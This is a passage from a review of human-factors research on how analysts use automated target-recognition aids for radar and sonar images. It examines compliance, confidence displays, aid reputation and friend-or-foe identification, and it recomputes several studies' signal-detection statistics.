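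A change of 0.25 in d′ matters in practice. If half the objects are targets, a neutral analyst whose d′ rises from 1.1 to 1.35 goes from 71 correct answers in 100 to 75. The researchers describe the differences as close to zero and found no significant effect of reliability on them. But that test only compares the three differences with one another, so it would not detect an aid that raised d′ by the same amount at every level of reliability.

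Twelve people are also too few to show that d′ stayed the same. Blocks averaged about 170 objects. If half were targets, chance alone would give the average change in d′ a margin of error of roughly 0.2 in either direction, even if the aid affected every analyst identically. The experiment therefore cannot rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss.

The published rates also don't separate compliance from reliance, because they combine marked and unmarked objects. The analysts with the 80 percent aid may have accepted more of the marked objects, or they may have become less strict about everything in the image. Accepting more marked objects should raise d′ a little, because a mark that is right 80 percent of the time is evidence of a target unless targets are just as common among the unmarked objects. Becoming less strict about the whole image would not change d′. With the 33 percent aid, analysts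 may have rejected real targets because the aid had marked them, or looked less carefully at the rest of the image. Separate rates for marked and unmarked objects would show which explanation is right.

### A figure for each object

Setter and colleagues argue that these shifts could still be useful if the aid gave a separate reliability figure for each object, and if objects with high figures really were more likely to be targets. They expect that analysts who relaxed their criterion for those objects would find more targets without a matching rise in false alarms.

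A hypothetical case shows when this works. An analyst examines 1,000 objects, half of them targets, with a d′ of 1.1 and an unaided c of 0.2, close to the averages in the experiment. An aid gives 500 of the objects a high figure and the rest a low one, and targets make up 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. The aid and the analyst make their mistakes independently. The analyst shifts by the same amounts as in the experiment, 0.34 toward "target" for high figures and 0.26 away from it for low ones.

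| What the analyst does | Targets found | False reports | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the figures | 318 | 113 | 705 |
| Relaxes for high figures only | 366 | 125 | 741 |
| Relaxes for high figures, tightens for low ones | 356 | 97 | 759 |
| Copies the aid | 400 | 100 | 800 |
| Shifts by the best amount | 410 | 90 | 820 |

An analyst who is less strict about objects with high figures finds more targets, but false reports also rise, from 113 to 125. False reports fall only if the analyst is also stricter about objects with low figures. The experiment gives some reason to expect this, since the 33 percent aid made people stricter. The argument therefore holds, but it depends on both shifts, and the researchers describe only one.

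Analysts also shift their criterion too little to get the full benefit of the aid. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is ln β / d′, which is −1.26 for the high figures and +1.26 for the low ones. An analyst who shifted only as far as those in the experiment would do better than one without the aid, but worse than one who always copied its answer.

However, small shifts are safer when the figures are wrong. If half the objects in each group were targets, so that the figures contained no information, an analyst making the small shifts would be right 698 times, seven fewer than without the aid. One making the "best" shifts would be right 602 times. This could happen when a recogniser is used on new terrain, unless its developers have checked there that objects with higher figures are still more likely to be targets.

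The calculation also assumes that people can change their criterion from one object to the next. In the experiment, a single figure applied to 12 images in a row, which gave the analysts time to settle on how strict to be.

### Telling people about errors and letting them see the errors

The Israeli analysts were told that an aid was 80 percent reliable, and they also saw rectangles that were right 80 percent of the time. Either the figure or the rectangles could have changed their behaviour. An expert who saw several rectangles around obvious distractors would probably have grown cautious without hearing the figure. To isolate the figure's effect, researchers need to show all the analysts the same rectangles and tell only half of the analysts the figure.

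Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this using sonar images of the seafloor. Their 70 participants came from Dalhousie University in Canada, were 20 years old on average and had no experience of mine detection. They clicked where they saw a mine, or on a box labelled "no mine". After a training block with feedback, each completed two blocks of 50 images without an aid and two blocks of 100 with one. Half the images in every block contained a mine.

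The aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It was right in 83 percent of cases in both aided blocks, but the researchers changed which errors it made.

| Aid's setting | Mines marked | Images without a mine marked | Share of marks that were right | Share of "no mine" reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 39 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 87% | 80% |
| High false-alarm rate | 45 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 79% | 88% |

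Before each aided block, half the participants were told whether the aid's false-alarm rate was high or low, along with a percentage. The others were told nothing about the rate. The uninformed participants' average criterion was 1.12 at the low rate and 1.01 at the high rate, so they reported mines more readily when the aid did. The informed participants' average criteria were 1.12 and 1.09, which did not differ significantly.

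Information kept the criterion steady in the sonar experiment but moved it in the Israeli one. These results are compatible because the two groups learned different things. The Israeli analysts learned that the share of correct marks had changed from 80 to 33 percent, or the reverse, which is a strong reason to treat marks differently. In the sonar experiment, that share changed only between 87 and 79 percent, and the absence of a mark became more trustworthy as marks became less so. A person who understood this had little reason to report more mines overall.

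Knocton and colleagues consider the uninformed group's shift undesirable because mines were equally common in both blocks. That is a fair objection to copying the aid, but the participants who followed it toward a lower criterion were moving in the right direction, though perhaps for the wrong reason. When half the images contain a mine and both errors matter equally, the best unaided criterion is 0, so a criterion above 1 is very strict. Combined with the accuracy of 81 to 82 percent in the aided blocks, a criterion that high implies that people found a little under two-thirds of the mines and almost never reported one that was not there.

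Participants who were told how reliable the aid was trusted it more, regardless of its setting, which had no significant effect on trust. Being told did not significantly improve their sensitivity or their confidence in their own answers. The higher trust ratings also do not show that trust was better calibrated, because both groups used the same aid.

The printed script also misstated the aid's false alarm rate as 24 or 12 percent of trials. The true figures were half that, because the percentages applied only to images without a mine. The script also seems to state that the high setting might find fewer mines, when it found more. If the experimenters read the script out as printed, the informed group gained trust in the aid from a partly wrong description.

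The aid did not improve performance in either group. Participants were right 84 percent of the time in their second unaided block, compared with 81 and 82 percent in the aided blocks. With the high setting, their sensitivity was significantly lower than in that unaided block. They scored only 70 percent in the first unaided block, but the later improvement was mostly due to learning. Knocton and colleagues suggest that trained operators would spot the aid's errors more quickly. They also recommend testing the effect of telling people what share of the aid's marks are correct, as Setter and colleagues did with their analysts.

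### Trained operators who had to judge the aid for themselves

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied people whose experience was closer to that of the Israeli analysts. They analysed results from 36 active-duty US military personnel with formal training in searching sonar images for threats on the seabed. The participants knew which type of object the software was meant to mark, but the researchers did not tell them how often it was right, so they had to find out by using it.

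Each operator searched long sonar scans in four sessions while staying awake for about 24 hours. One session, in the morning or early evening of the first day, had no cues. In the other three, software marked possible targets with dashed circles, and the operator had to accept or reject each one. The software's accuracy matched that of systems in service and stayed the same throughout, but the researchers withheld the figures for security reasons.

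When the operators were alert, they found 79.4 percent of the main targets with cues and 78.7 percent without. Each scan contained only five of these targets, so a person's hit rate could change only in steps of 20 points, and a small benefit would have been hard to detect. The search took an average of 103 minutes with cues and 89 without, but the evidence for a real difference was weak. The false-alarm rates, 82 and 80 percent, are harder to compare because rejecting a wrong cue counted as a correct rejection, and only the aided sessions had cues to reject.

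The acceptance figures are more informative because they cover only objects the software had marked. In their first aided session, operators accepted 78 percent of correct cues and 27 percent of wrong ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of −0.08. They could evidently tell many wrong cues from correct ones without knowing the software's accuracy. By the last session, after a night without sleep, they accepted 81 percent of correct cues and 23 percent of wrong ones, and c was −0.06.

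Trust fell during the same period, from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale. This fits Patton and Wickens' finding that trust and use are only loosely connected. Smith and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to fatigue, partly because ratings of familiarity with the software did not change. But people also saw more of the software's errors in each session, and someone who judges an aid by its record could lose trust in it without being tired. The study cannot separate these explanations, because everyone who used the software repeatedly also lost sleep. It also had no night session without cues, so the researchers do not credit the cues with keeping detection steady. In an earlier study, operators had kept up their performance overnight without cues.

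Fatigue or repetition made operators' confidence ratings a less reliable guide for other people. Ratings for correct detections stayed about the same, but ratings for false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 out of 5. In real missions, commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or neutralise a threat. Smith and colleagues suggest that a confidence value on each cue might help operators judge the software, but they call its benefit an open question.

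### Recent work with radar images

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people search SAR images with an automated aid. There is plenty of research on the software itself. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) surveys about 260 contributions on datasets, recognition methods, measures of performance and results, but its stated scope does not include how analysts use the output.

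*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes software that answers questions from a manual on identifying radars, antennas and command posts. On a test of that material, the software scored 8 out of 10, the same as four image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force, and took 7.1 minutes, compared with their average of 26.5. The analysts have not yet used it in an experiment, so there is no evidence of when they would accept or reject its answers.

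*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how members of the United States Military Academy and the general public decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants learn how much training and testing an AI or human adviser has had. They answer once before seeing the advice, so the researchers can observe directly whether the advice changes their minds. The same procedure would suit radar images, where Setter and colleagues had to infer the aid's influence by comparing blocks.

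USC ICT's *Adaptive Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Recognition Training (ASIRT)* (2024) describes a US prototype for training people to read radar images. Trainees use a phone or tablet to walk around a virtual tank or rocket launcher and switch between the optical and radar views. The developers expect this to improve recognition but had not yet reported results from trainees, and the project does not test an aid that marks targets.

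The Haifa researchers later studied two other kinds of help, magnification and an information window, in *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (2008). *Human performance modelling for image analyst decision support design* (Zelnio and Fendley, 2018) tested an automated aid that helped people classify objects in optical and radar images. The aid made people more accurate and confident but slower. They trusted it more with optical images, yet their aided answers were more accurate with radar images. An analyst's trust may therefore depend partly on how easy the image is to read, and telling the analyst the aid's true reliability would not necessarily correct for that.

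## How an aid's confidence figures and reputation change compliance

A stated reliability applies to an aid as a whole. Some aids also attach a confidence figure to each report, as SAIP did for every vehicle it named. This figure, called system confidence, should help analysts choose which reports to accept. Spain (2009) tested whether it does, using simulated radar images and an aid that some participants believed was an expert and others a novice. People reported more targets when system confidence was higher, and somewhat more when they believed the aid was an expert. With the noisier images, they would have scored better by following the confidence figure alone.

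### Icy aircraft and X-rayed luggage

Much of the case for showing an aid's confidence came from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Spain gives as 70 percent. The others saw its current confidence, which was 89, 50 or 25 percent. This second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work.

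In 2022, NDIA, an American defence industry association, published slides that still presented this display as a way to improve trust calibration. The result may not carry over to image analysis, because a pilot can tell from the aircraft's behaviour that a response is failing, while an analyst who wrongly reports a launcher gets no such warning from the image.

Research on reputation has produced mixed results. In Dijkstra's 1999 experiment, people judging three law cases relied too much on an "expert" computer system that was always wrong, although the attorney's notes always contained the right answer. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Effects of Information Source, Reliability, and Pedigree on Operator Interaction with Decision Support Systems*, gave participants more time to discover an adviser's mistakes. They screened luggage for contraband in 200 trials, with advice that was right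 70 or 90 percent of the time. The researchers presented the adviser as a human or a machine, and as an expert or a novice.

According to Spain, participants trusted the "expert" aid more than the "novice" aid. When the aids were right only 70 percent of the time, participants complied more with the "expert" than with the "novice" at the start, but less by the end. They apparently expected more of an expert and so judged its errors more harshly.

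### One second per image

Spain's 115 participants were students at Old Dominion University in Virginia. After the exclusion of nine who always gave the same answer, 106 remained, of whom 80 had the aid and 26 worked without it. Each image showed several small objects under random pixel noise for one second. Half the images had twice as much noise as the others. Enemy soldiers, Humvees and tanks faced left and friendly ones faced right, a far simpler rule than any that separates friend from foe in a real radar image.

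Half the aided participants read that their aid, "Super Contrast Detector", came from the country's top military research firm, had highly effective algorithms and was already in use in the Middle East. The others read that their aid, "Contrast Detector", came from a small technical college and had a limited database and relatively ineffective algorithms. The two aids performed identically. Participants had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could start.

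After each image vanished, the aid either gave no message or said that a target could be present, with a confidence of 25, 50 or 75 percent. A yellow, orange or red bar showed the same figure. In each set of 96 images, 24 came with each figure and 24 with no message. Spain told participants that the figure measured how closely the data matched stored templates, and that a higher figure meant a higher chance of a target. The figure always equalled the percentage of images in that group that contained a target, so "75%" meant that three in four did, but the written instructions did not explain this.

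Participants could learn this from experience, since they found out after every answer whether it was right. They started with 100 points, gained one for each right answer and lost one for each wrong one. After each aided image, they rated their trust in the diagnosis from 1 to 5.

### What the figures did

The table combines both kinds of image and both descriptions of the aid. The last column follows from the false-alarm rate and the number of images without a target.

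| System confidence | Images with a target, out of 24 | Trust | Share of images reported as containing a target (compliance) | False-alarm rate | False reports per 24 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6 | 2.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 12 | 2.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 5.8 |
| 75% | 18 | 3.07 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 3.8 |

Trust was significantly higher at 75 percent than at 50, but the difference between 50 and 25 was not significant. Compliance rose at each step from 25 to 75 percent. The unaided group reported a target in about half the images whatever the base rate, so the aid's messages must have caused the change. People may have been responding to the numbers or to what they had learned from feedback about the yellow, orange and red bars. Separating these effects would require figures that do not match the base rates, or a group that gets no feedback.

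The number of false reports fell from 6.5 to 3.8 even as the false-alarm rate rose, because that rate is a share of the images without a target, and only six of the 24 images marked 75 percent had none. Spain treats the rising rate as a drawback of showing confidence. But if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a person who can barely see the targets should say "target" every time the figure is 75 percent, which would give a false-alarm rate of 100 percent.

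The aid also did not appear to improve sensitivity. Average d′ was 0.29 with the aid and 0.31 without it, not a significant difference. However, Spain seems to have calculated d′ separately for each confidence level and then averaged the results, since the printed values for the separate levels average 0.31. This kind of average leaves out any benefit from the aid's confidence figures, which help by separating one group of images from another. All the images marked 75 percent have the same figure whether or not they contain a target, so d′ within that group reflects only what people saw in the image.

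Combined across groups, the rates in the table give about 24 hits on 36 targets and 16 false reports on 36 images without a target, a d′ of roughly 0.55. Combining the groups would hardly change the unaided participants' d′, because they saw no confidence figures. The aid therefore probably helped people tell images with targets from those without, although Spain did not test this. Copying the aid would have helped more. Someone who said "target" at 75 percent, "no target" at 25 percent and tossed a coin at 50 percent would also average 24 hits, but with only 12 false reports.

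Spain concludes that the confidence figures improved performance on the noisier images and impaired it on the clearer ones. The improvement is doubtful, because d′ on the noisier images ranged only from −0.10 to 0.06, which is no better than guessing. On the clearer images, d′ fell from 0.79 at 25 percent confidence to 0.45 at 75 percent. A high figure cannot have made people look less carefully, since the image had already disappeared when the figure appeared. It may have led them to give less weight to what they had seen.

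### Matching the odds

Spain defines optimal compliance as compliance equal to the figure, so that a person says "target" for 75 percent of the images marked 75 percent. Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching, and under the rules of this experiment it is a poor strategy. Suppose a person sees no difference between images with and without a target. If a share p of the images contain a target and the person says "target" for a share q of them, the average score per image is

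(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

When p is 0.75, a person who always says "target" is right 75 percent of the time and earns an average of 0.5 points per image. Matching earns only 0.25, because the person is right 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Participants were close to this position with the noisier images, where their d′ was about zero. Spain also found the most over-compliance with the "expert" aid on these images. The table applies the formula to that group.

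| System confidence | Actual compliance | Points per image when matching | Points at actual compliance | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

At 75 percent, over-compliance produced better scores than the supposed optimum, and even more compliance would have been better still. Over-compliance made no difference to the average score at 50 percent and lowered it only at 25 percent.

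The final scores show how much people lost by not following the figures. Following them without looking at the images would have earned an average of 124 points per session. Aided participants averaged 108.9 with the noisier images. They averaged 126.9 with the clearer images, but they could also use what they saw. At their average d′ of about 0.63 with the clearer images, ignoring the aid would have earned about 124 points, and combining image and figure in the best way would have earned about 136.

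*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) likewise found that people searching luggage with an aid fell far short of the best possible performance, and did worse than people in earlier, more abstract tasks.

An average compliance of 75 percent does not prove that each person was matching, since some may have said "target" every time while others went by the image alone. Spain suggests that matching, where it occurred, made the aid harder to judge. In a 2002 experiment by Wiegmann, people who matched could not accurately estimate an aid's reliability, possibly because they were trying to track both its record and their own.

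The advice to say "target" whenever the figure is 75 percent also depends on how errors are scored. If a false report counts as more than three times as bad as a missed target, the advice is wrong for someone who can't tell anything from the image.

In one of Spain's tables, the compliance figures for the noisier images conflict with the text. The table gives 55, 40 and 58 percent for the three confidence levels, but the text describes a rise at each step. The values seem to have shifted one column to the right, because the text gives 41 and 64 percent for the expert group at 25 and 50 percent confidence, while the table lists those figures under 50 and 75. The table's criterion values for these images seem to be in reverse order. The calculations above use the compliance figures in the text.

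### What the expert label did

People who believed that their aid was an expert trusted it more and reported more targets.

| Measure | "Expert" aid | "Novice" aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before using the aid (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 3.64 |
| Trust after a session (1 to 7) | 3.31 | 2.84 |
| Trust in individual reports (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.50 |
| Compliance | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.51 | 0.45 |
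| Estimated reliability | 57% | 50% |

All these differences were significant except the last (p = 0.06). The label did not significantly affect final scores. The gap in trust on the seven-point scale shrank from 1.18 before use to 0.47 afterwards, although the two questionnaires were worded slightly differently. Experience therefore seems to have weakened the effect of reputation without removing it.

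Unlike Madhavan and Wiegmann's participants, these students never came to comply more with the novice. Spain suggests they judged the aid less harshly because it gave them a degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no. They also had little reason to fault the aid when an image was empty, since an empty image does not contradict a message that a target could be present.

The label mattered most when the image was hard to read. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss) reports results from 41 students on the same task. These students may be among the 115, so the paper may not be independent confirmation. On the noisier images with a 75 percent confidence figure, the expert-label group reported a target in an average of 20.3 of 24 images, and the novice-label group in 17.8. At 50 percent, the averages were 15.7 and 12.8. The label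 had no significant effect on the clearer images.

These reports depended little on whether a target was present. The published averages imply that, at 75 percent, the novice group reported a target in about 74 percent of the noisy images, whether or not they contained one. The expert group reported one in about 84 percent of images with a target and 87 percent of those without. The label thus made people more likely to report a target without making them any better at recognising one.

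It is unclear which description caused the difference, because everyone who used the aid had read one. An unflattering description can also increase trust. In Madhavan's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, 40 students searched X-ray images of luggage for knives with an aid that was right 70 percent of the time in one half of the task and 90 percent in the other. Some got no information about the aid. Others read about its functions, and read that it was new and that its credibility was not yet established. Those who read the description gave higher trust ratings (6.90 against 5.59) and agreed with more of the aid's alarms (62 percent against 55), though the difference in agreement was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

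The informed group agreed with more of the aid's alarms, which was not necessarily an improvement, although Madhavan calls the group's use of the aid more appropriate. Only one bag in five contained a knife, so if the 70 percent aid was equally accurate for bags with and without knives, only about 37 percent of its alarms were right. Under the same assumption, about 90 percent of its "no knife" reports were right, so the informed group's greater acceptance of those reports (74 percent against 63 percent) is easier to defend.

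### Whether people misread the low figures

Spain argues that participants took the analogical route to trust, reading a low confidence figure as a sign of a poor aid rather than a sign that a target was unlikely. At every level, targets were present as often as the aid's figure implied, but people trusted the aid less when the figure was low. Many wrote afterwards that they had relied on it only at 75 percent because they thought it was wrong at 50 and 25.

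The trust ratings do not establish this, because of how the question was worded. Participants rated whether they trusted "the system's diagnosis", and the only diagnosis was that a target could be present. Someone who took the analytic route and worked out that only one in four of the 25 percent reports came with a target could reasonably give that diagnosis a low rating. The novice group estimated the aid's reliability at 50 percent, which fits this reading, because exactly half the messages were right if every message counts as a claim that there is a target.

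For the same reason, it is unclear what counts as complying with a 25 percent report. Spain counted a "target" answer as compliance, but a person who answers "no target" because the figure is low is also using the aid's information. The aid never reported that there was no target, so the experiment could not measure reliance.

The criterion was −0.01 with no message, 0.26 when the aid reported 25 percent, −0.09 at 50 percent and −0.54 at 75 percent. The 25 percent report thus made people stricter by 0.27, almost exactly as much as the 33 percent aid did with Setter and colleagues' analysts. People treated the low figure as a weak "no target" report, even though they said they did not trust it.

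Changes over time are better evidence that people were not learning what the figures meant. On the clearer images, compliance with 75 percent reports fell from 74 to 63 percent, although feedback kept showing that three in four of these reports were right. Compliance with 25 percent reports also fell, from 36 to 28 percent between the first and second sessions, which was an improvement. Participants may simply have become more confident in their own judgment of the images. The timing is also uncertain, because the analysis covers three sessions but the procedure describes only two. Spain may have divided each session into three blocks.

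### Reporting the likelier outcome

Spain proposes that an aid should always report its confidence in whichever outcome is more likely. Instead of "25 percent confident that a target is present", it would display "75 percent confident that no target is present". The proposal draws on research by Yates and colleagues (1998), which suggests that people misinterpret confidence figures below 50 percent. Spain acknowledges, however, that people are bad at interpreting negative statements.

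The two messages give the same probability, so the change could help only by altering how people interpret it. It would at least make reliance measurable and remove doubt about what counts as compliance. But a confident "target" and an equally confident "no target" might affect people to different degrees. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), as its title indicates, found that people wrongly rejected confident judgments when these were accusations.

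The proposal has a bigger problem when targets are rare. In the earlier example of a single launcher in 100 square kilometres, only about 7 of every 100 marks were right. Under the proposal, all those marks would carry a message such as "93 percent confident that no target is present", although a 7 percent chance of a missile launcher may well justify a closer look. Acting on the more likely outcome is right only when a miss and a false alarm are about equally bad, as they were in Spain's scoring. For a search, displaying the chance of a target next to the usual chance for that kind of terrain would make more sense, because the analyst could then see that 7 percent is higher than usual.

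### Later evidence on showing confidence

The form of the display may matter less than designers hope. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, studied confidence displays that used numbers, bars, pie charts, colours, words or faces. When people chose a prescription drug plan with an aid's help, their trust and performance were no different with or without a confidence display. Price suspects that they went by the aid's reliability instead, and recommends testing any such display against having none. None of the studies covered by a recent review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, directly compared different ways of communicating confidence.

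Accurate confidence figures can also change which advice people accept without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted more high-confidence than low-confidence recommendations but decided no better overall, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. This could easily happen with radar images, since trees that hide part of a launcher from the software also hide it from the analyst. A low figure may then lead the analyst to check objects that neither can identify.

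The same paper reports that, in work by Rechkemmer and Yin, an AI's stated confidence affected what people believed about its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and its influence depended heavily on the quality of the explanation. Compliance followed the confidence figures much more closely in Spain's experiment, perhaps because participants had no other information to use once the image was gone.

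An aid's high confidence does the most harm when its advice is wrong. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994) found that people were more likely to accept a wrong decision from an automated aid when it expressed more confidence, and examined less information before doing so. A 2026 experiment, *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. People were right 40 percent of the time after wrong advice given with high confidence and 45 percent after wrong advice given with low confidence, but the relevant test fell just short of significance (p = 0.066).

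Spain's aid was never overconfident, because the experiment set its figures equal to the base rates. A recogniser in service can be. Neural networks often attach high confidence to wrong answers, and a figure that is correct in one area can be badly wrong in another. Suppose that half the objects in one area are targets, and that a recogniser's "75 percent" is correct there. A target must then be three times as likely as another object to produce that report. In a second area, where only one object in 100 is a target, the same report implies odds of 3 to 99, or a chance of about 3 percent. An analyst who learned in the first area to accept such reports would be wrong about almost all of them in the second.

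A more confident aid can also make its user more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. A commander who received confidence ratings from both an analyst and the aid might mistake them for independent opinions, even though the aid's rating had partly shaped the analyst's.

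Some researchers have tried adjusting confidence figures to suit the way people use them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusted an accurate model's probabilities using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities, for instance by treating small ones as larger than they are. The adjustment improved people's decisions. The paper also describes a 2022 study in which people became more accurate when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This is plausible where people shift their criterion too little, as Spain's participants did. But an exaggerated figure would do more harm on unfamiliar terrain, and an analyst who compared the figures with the aid's record would find that they didn't match.

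Even a perfectly accurate figure may not be enough for good decisions, according to an argument by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez that *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* sets out. It concerns how the aid's confidence, a, combines with the person's own, h. A sensible person becomes more willing to report a target as either rises. That works only if targets really are at least as common when both are higher. The alignment error measures the worst exception:

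MAE = max [P(target | a, h) − P(target | a′, h′)], over all a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

In a hypothetical example, both the software and the analyst are highly confident that trucks about as long as a launcher are launchers. Of the objects that the software rates at 70 percent and the analyst is sure about, 60 percent are launchers. Of those that the software rates at 60 percent and the analyst is less sure about, 75 percent are launchers, because few trucks fall into that group. The alignment error is then at least 0.15. The software's figures could still be right on average, since each figure also covers objects about which the analyst is more or less confident. But an analyst who reports the first group and rejects the second is choosing the group with the smaller share of launchers, and showing the figures more clearly would not correct that.

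## How a friend-or-foe decision is reached from a radar image

An analyst who correctly recognizes a vehicle's type may still not know whose it is. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, and one army's T-72 looks much like the other's in a radar image. The analyst then needs information from outside the image to decide whether the vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral (combat identification). Friendly vehicles may answer a coded query or report their positions, and intelligence staff may know which forces are in the area. Often, though, the analyst knows only that no friendly signal has arrived, which is weaker evidence of an enemy than it seems.

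### What the image leaves open

Soldiers who can see a vehicle look for flags, painted symbols and colours. These markings hardly affect a radar echo, which depends on the vehicle's shape and materials. In the 1991 Gulf War, allied crews put fluorescent orange panels on their vehicles, some with chevrons in infrared-reflective paint. Bryant and Smith (2011) report in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* that dust and smoke often hid the panels and that rain and fog could mask the infrared reflections. Radar works in these conditions, but a radar image would not show the colour or the chevrons.

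A vehicle's type shows whether it is friendly or hostile only if just one side uses that type, and even then the decision is only as reliable as the identification. If only the enemy has a certain launcher, but one in five objects that the software labels as that launcher is really a friendly truck, then an object with that label is hostile 80 percent of the time. Recognition software loses accuracy on new terrain, so the percentage could be much lower there.

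At fine resolution, side skirts or fuel drums could suggest which army a vehicle belongs to if only one army fits them, but crews can add or remove such equipment. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian military research, Bryant (2009) expects friendly, neutral and enemy forces to increasingly use similar or identical equipment.

One experiment in that research programme tested the effect of such overlap. Participants played an infantry soldier in a computer simulation and had to shoot only enemies. When friends might carry a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy, participants tended to shoot more friends. When the enemies' own features became uncertain, participants shot fewer enemies but no more friends. An analyst faces the first situation when an ally drives the same tank as the enemy.

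### Signals from friendly vehicles

The oldest remedy for mistaking friend for foe is a transponder, a device that sends a coded reply when it receives the right query. Air forces call this identification friend or foe (IFF). The United States adapted it for ground vehicles in the Battlefield Combat Identification System. When a gunner uses the laser rangefinder, the system sends an encrypted query toward the target. If a friendly vehicle's transponder sends back an encrypted reply, a light comes on in the gunner's sight. If no reply comes, a recorded voice reports the target as "unknown". The process takes less than a second and works at distances of up to 5.5 kilometres between ground vehicles and 8 kilometres from the air.

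Such a system needs working equipment at both ends and a clear line of sight. Dust and humidity can disrupt the signals. An enemy could imitate the friendly reply, so forces encrypt it and change the keys often. A crew with an outdated key may then not answer correctly. An aircraft that makes radar images from tens of kilometres away would be out of range of this particular system.

A radar tag uses the imaging radar's own pulses instead of a separate query. It receives a pulse, adds a code and sends it back, and the processor can then mark the vehicle's position in the image. Sandia National Laboratories has developed tags of this kind. Because the friendly mark and the vehicle appear in the same image, an analyst does not have to match one against the other. But an ally without tags would still look like an unknown vehicle, as would a friendly tank whose tag had a flat battery, was behind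 a hill or did not cover the radar's frequency. An enemy with a captured tag might look friendly.

In blue-force tracking, each friendly vehicle finds its own position by satellite and reports it over a network, and all the positions appear together on a map. The US Army fitted vehicles in Iraq with this equipment in the early 2000s. An analyst can compare the map with a radar image without querying the vehicles.

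The comparison goes wrong when the map is out of date. According to Bryant and Smith, such systems typically lag by several minutes. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres in three minutes, which is nearly half the width of a square scene of 10 square kilometres. A late report can both leave a friendly tank unmarked at its new position and cause a hostile tank near the old position to be mistaken for it.

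Movement also shifts a vehicle within the radar image. The processor places echoes along the flight path partly by their frequency, and a vehicle driving toward the radar returns a higher frequency, just as a stationary point farther ahead would. The shift is

Δx = r × u / v

where r is the range, u the vehicle's speed toward the radar and v the aircraft's speed. At a range of 5 kilometres, a vehicle approaching at 5 metres a second appears 250 metres from its true position if the aircraft flies at 100 metres a second. Even an up-to-date report might then seem to belong to a different vehicle.

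Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. They also blame human errors and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles rather than imaging the ground, but its operators also had to decide what to do about an object that had not identified itself as friendly.

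### Location, movement and intelligence

Without a signal, analysts can consider where a vehicle is and what surrounds it. A tank inside a known enemy base is probably hostile, and one in the middle of a friendly column is probably not. This evidence can mislead when the information behind it is out of date. Friendly troops may have advanced past yesterday's front line, and the Minab school was once inside a naval compound's perimeter.

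Comparing two images can show that a vehicle has arrived, left or changed position, but not why. Tanks from either side may use the same road, and a civilian lorry may follow them because no other road is open.

Intelligence warnings also change how people interpret what they see. Bryant describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was friendly, neutral or hostile. Before some sets of trials, they read a warning of a general threat. They then reported more hostile soldiers, but they did not identify significantly more of the soldiers who really were hostile, and they mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies. The warning seems to have made them more willing to call a soldier hostile without making them better at telling hostile soldiers from the others.

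If a warning is accurate, hostile forces are more common than usual and people should be readier to report them. But that readiness becomes dangerous if it persists after the facts have changed. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* argues that soldiers need practice in resisting their expectations when they are anxious or short of sleep, as well as training in target recognition.

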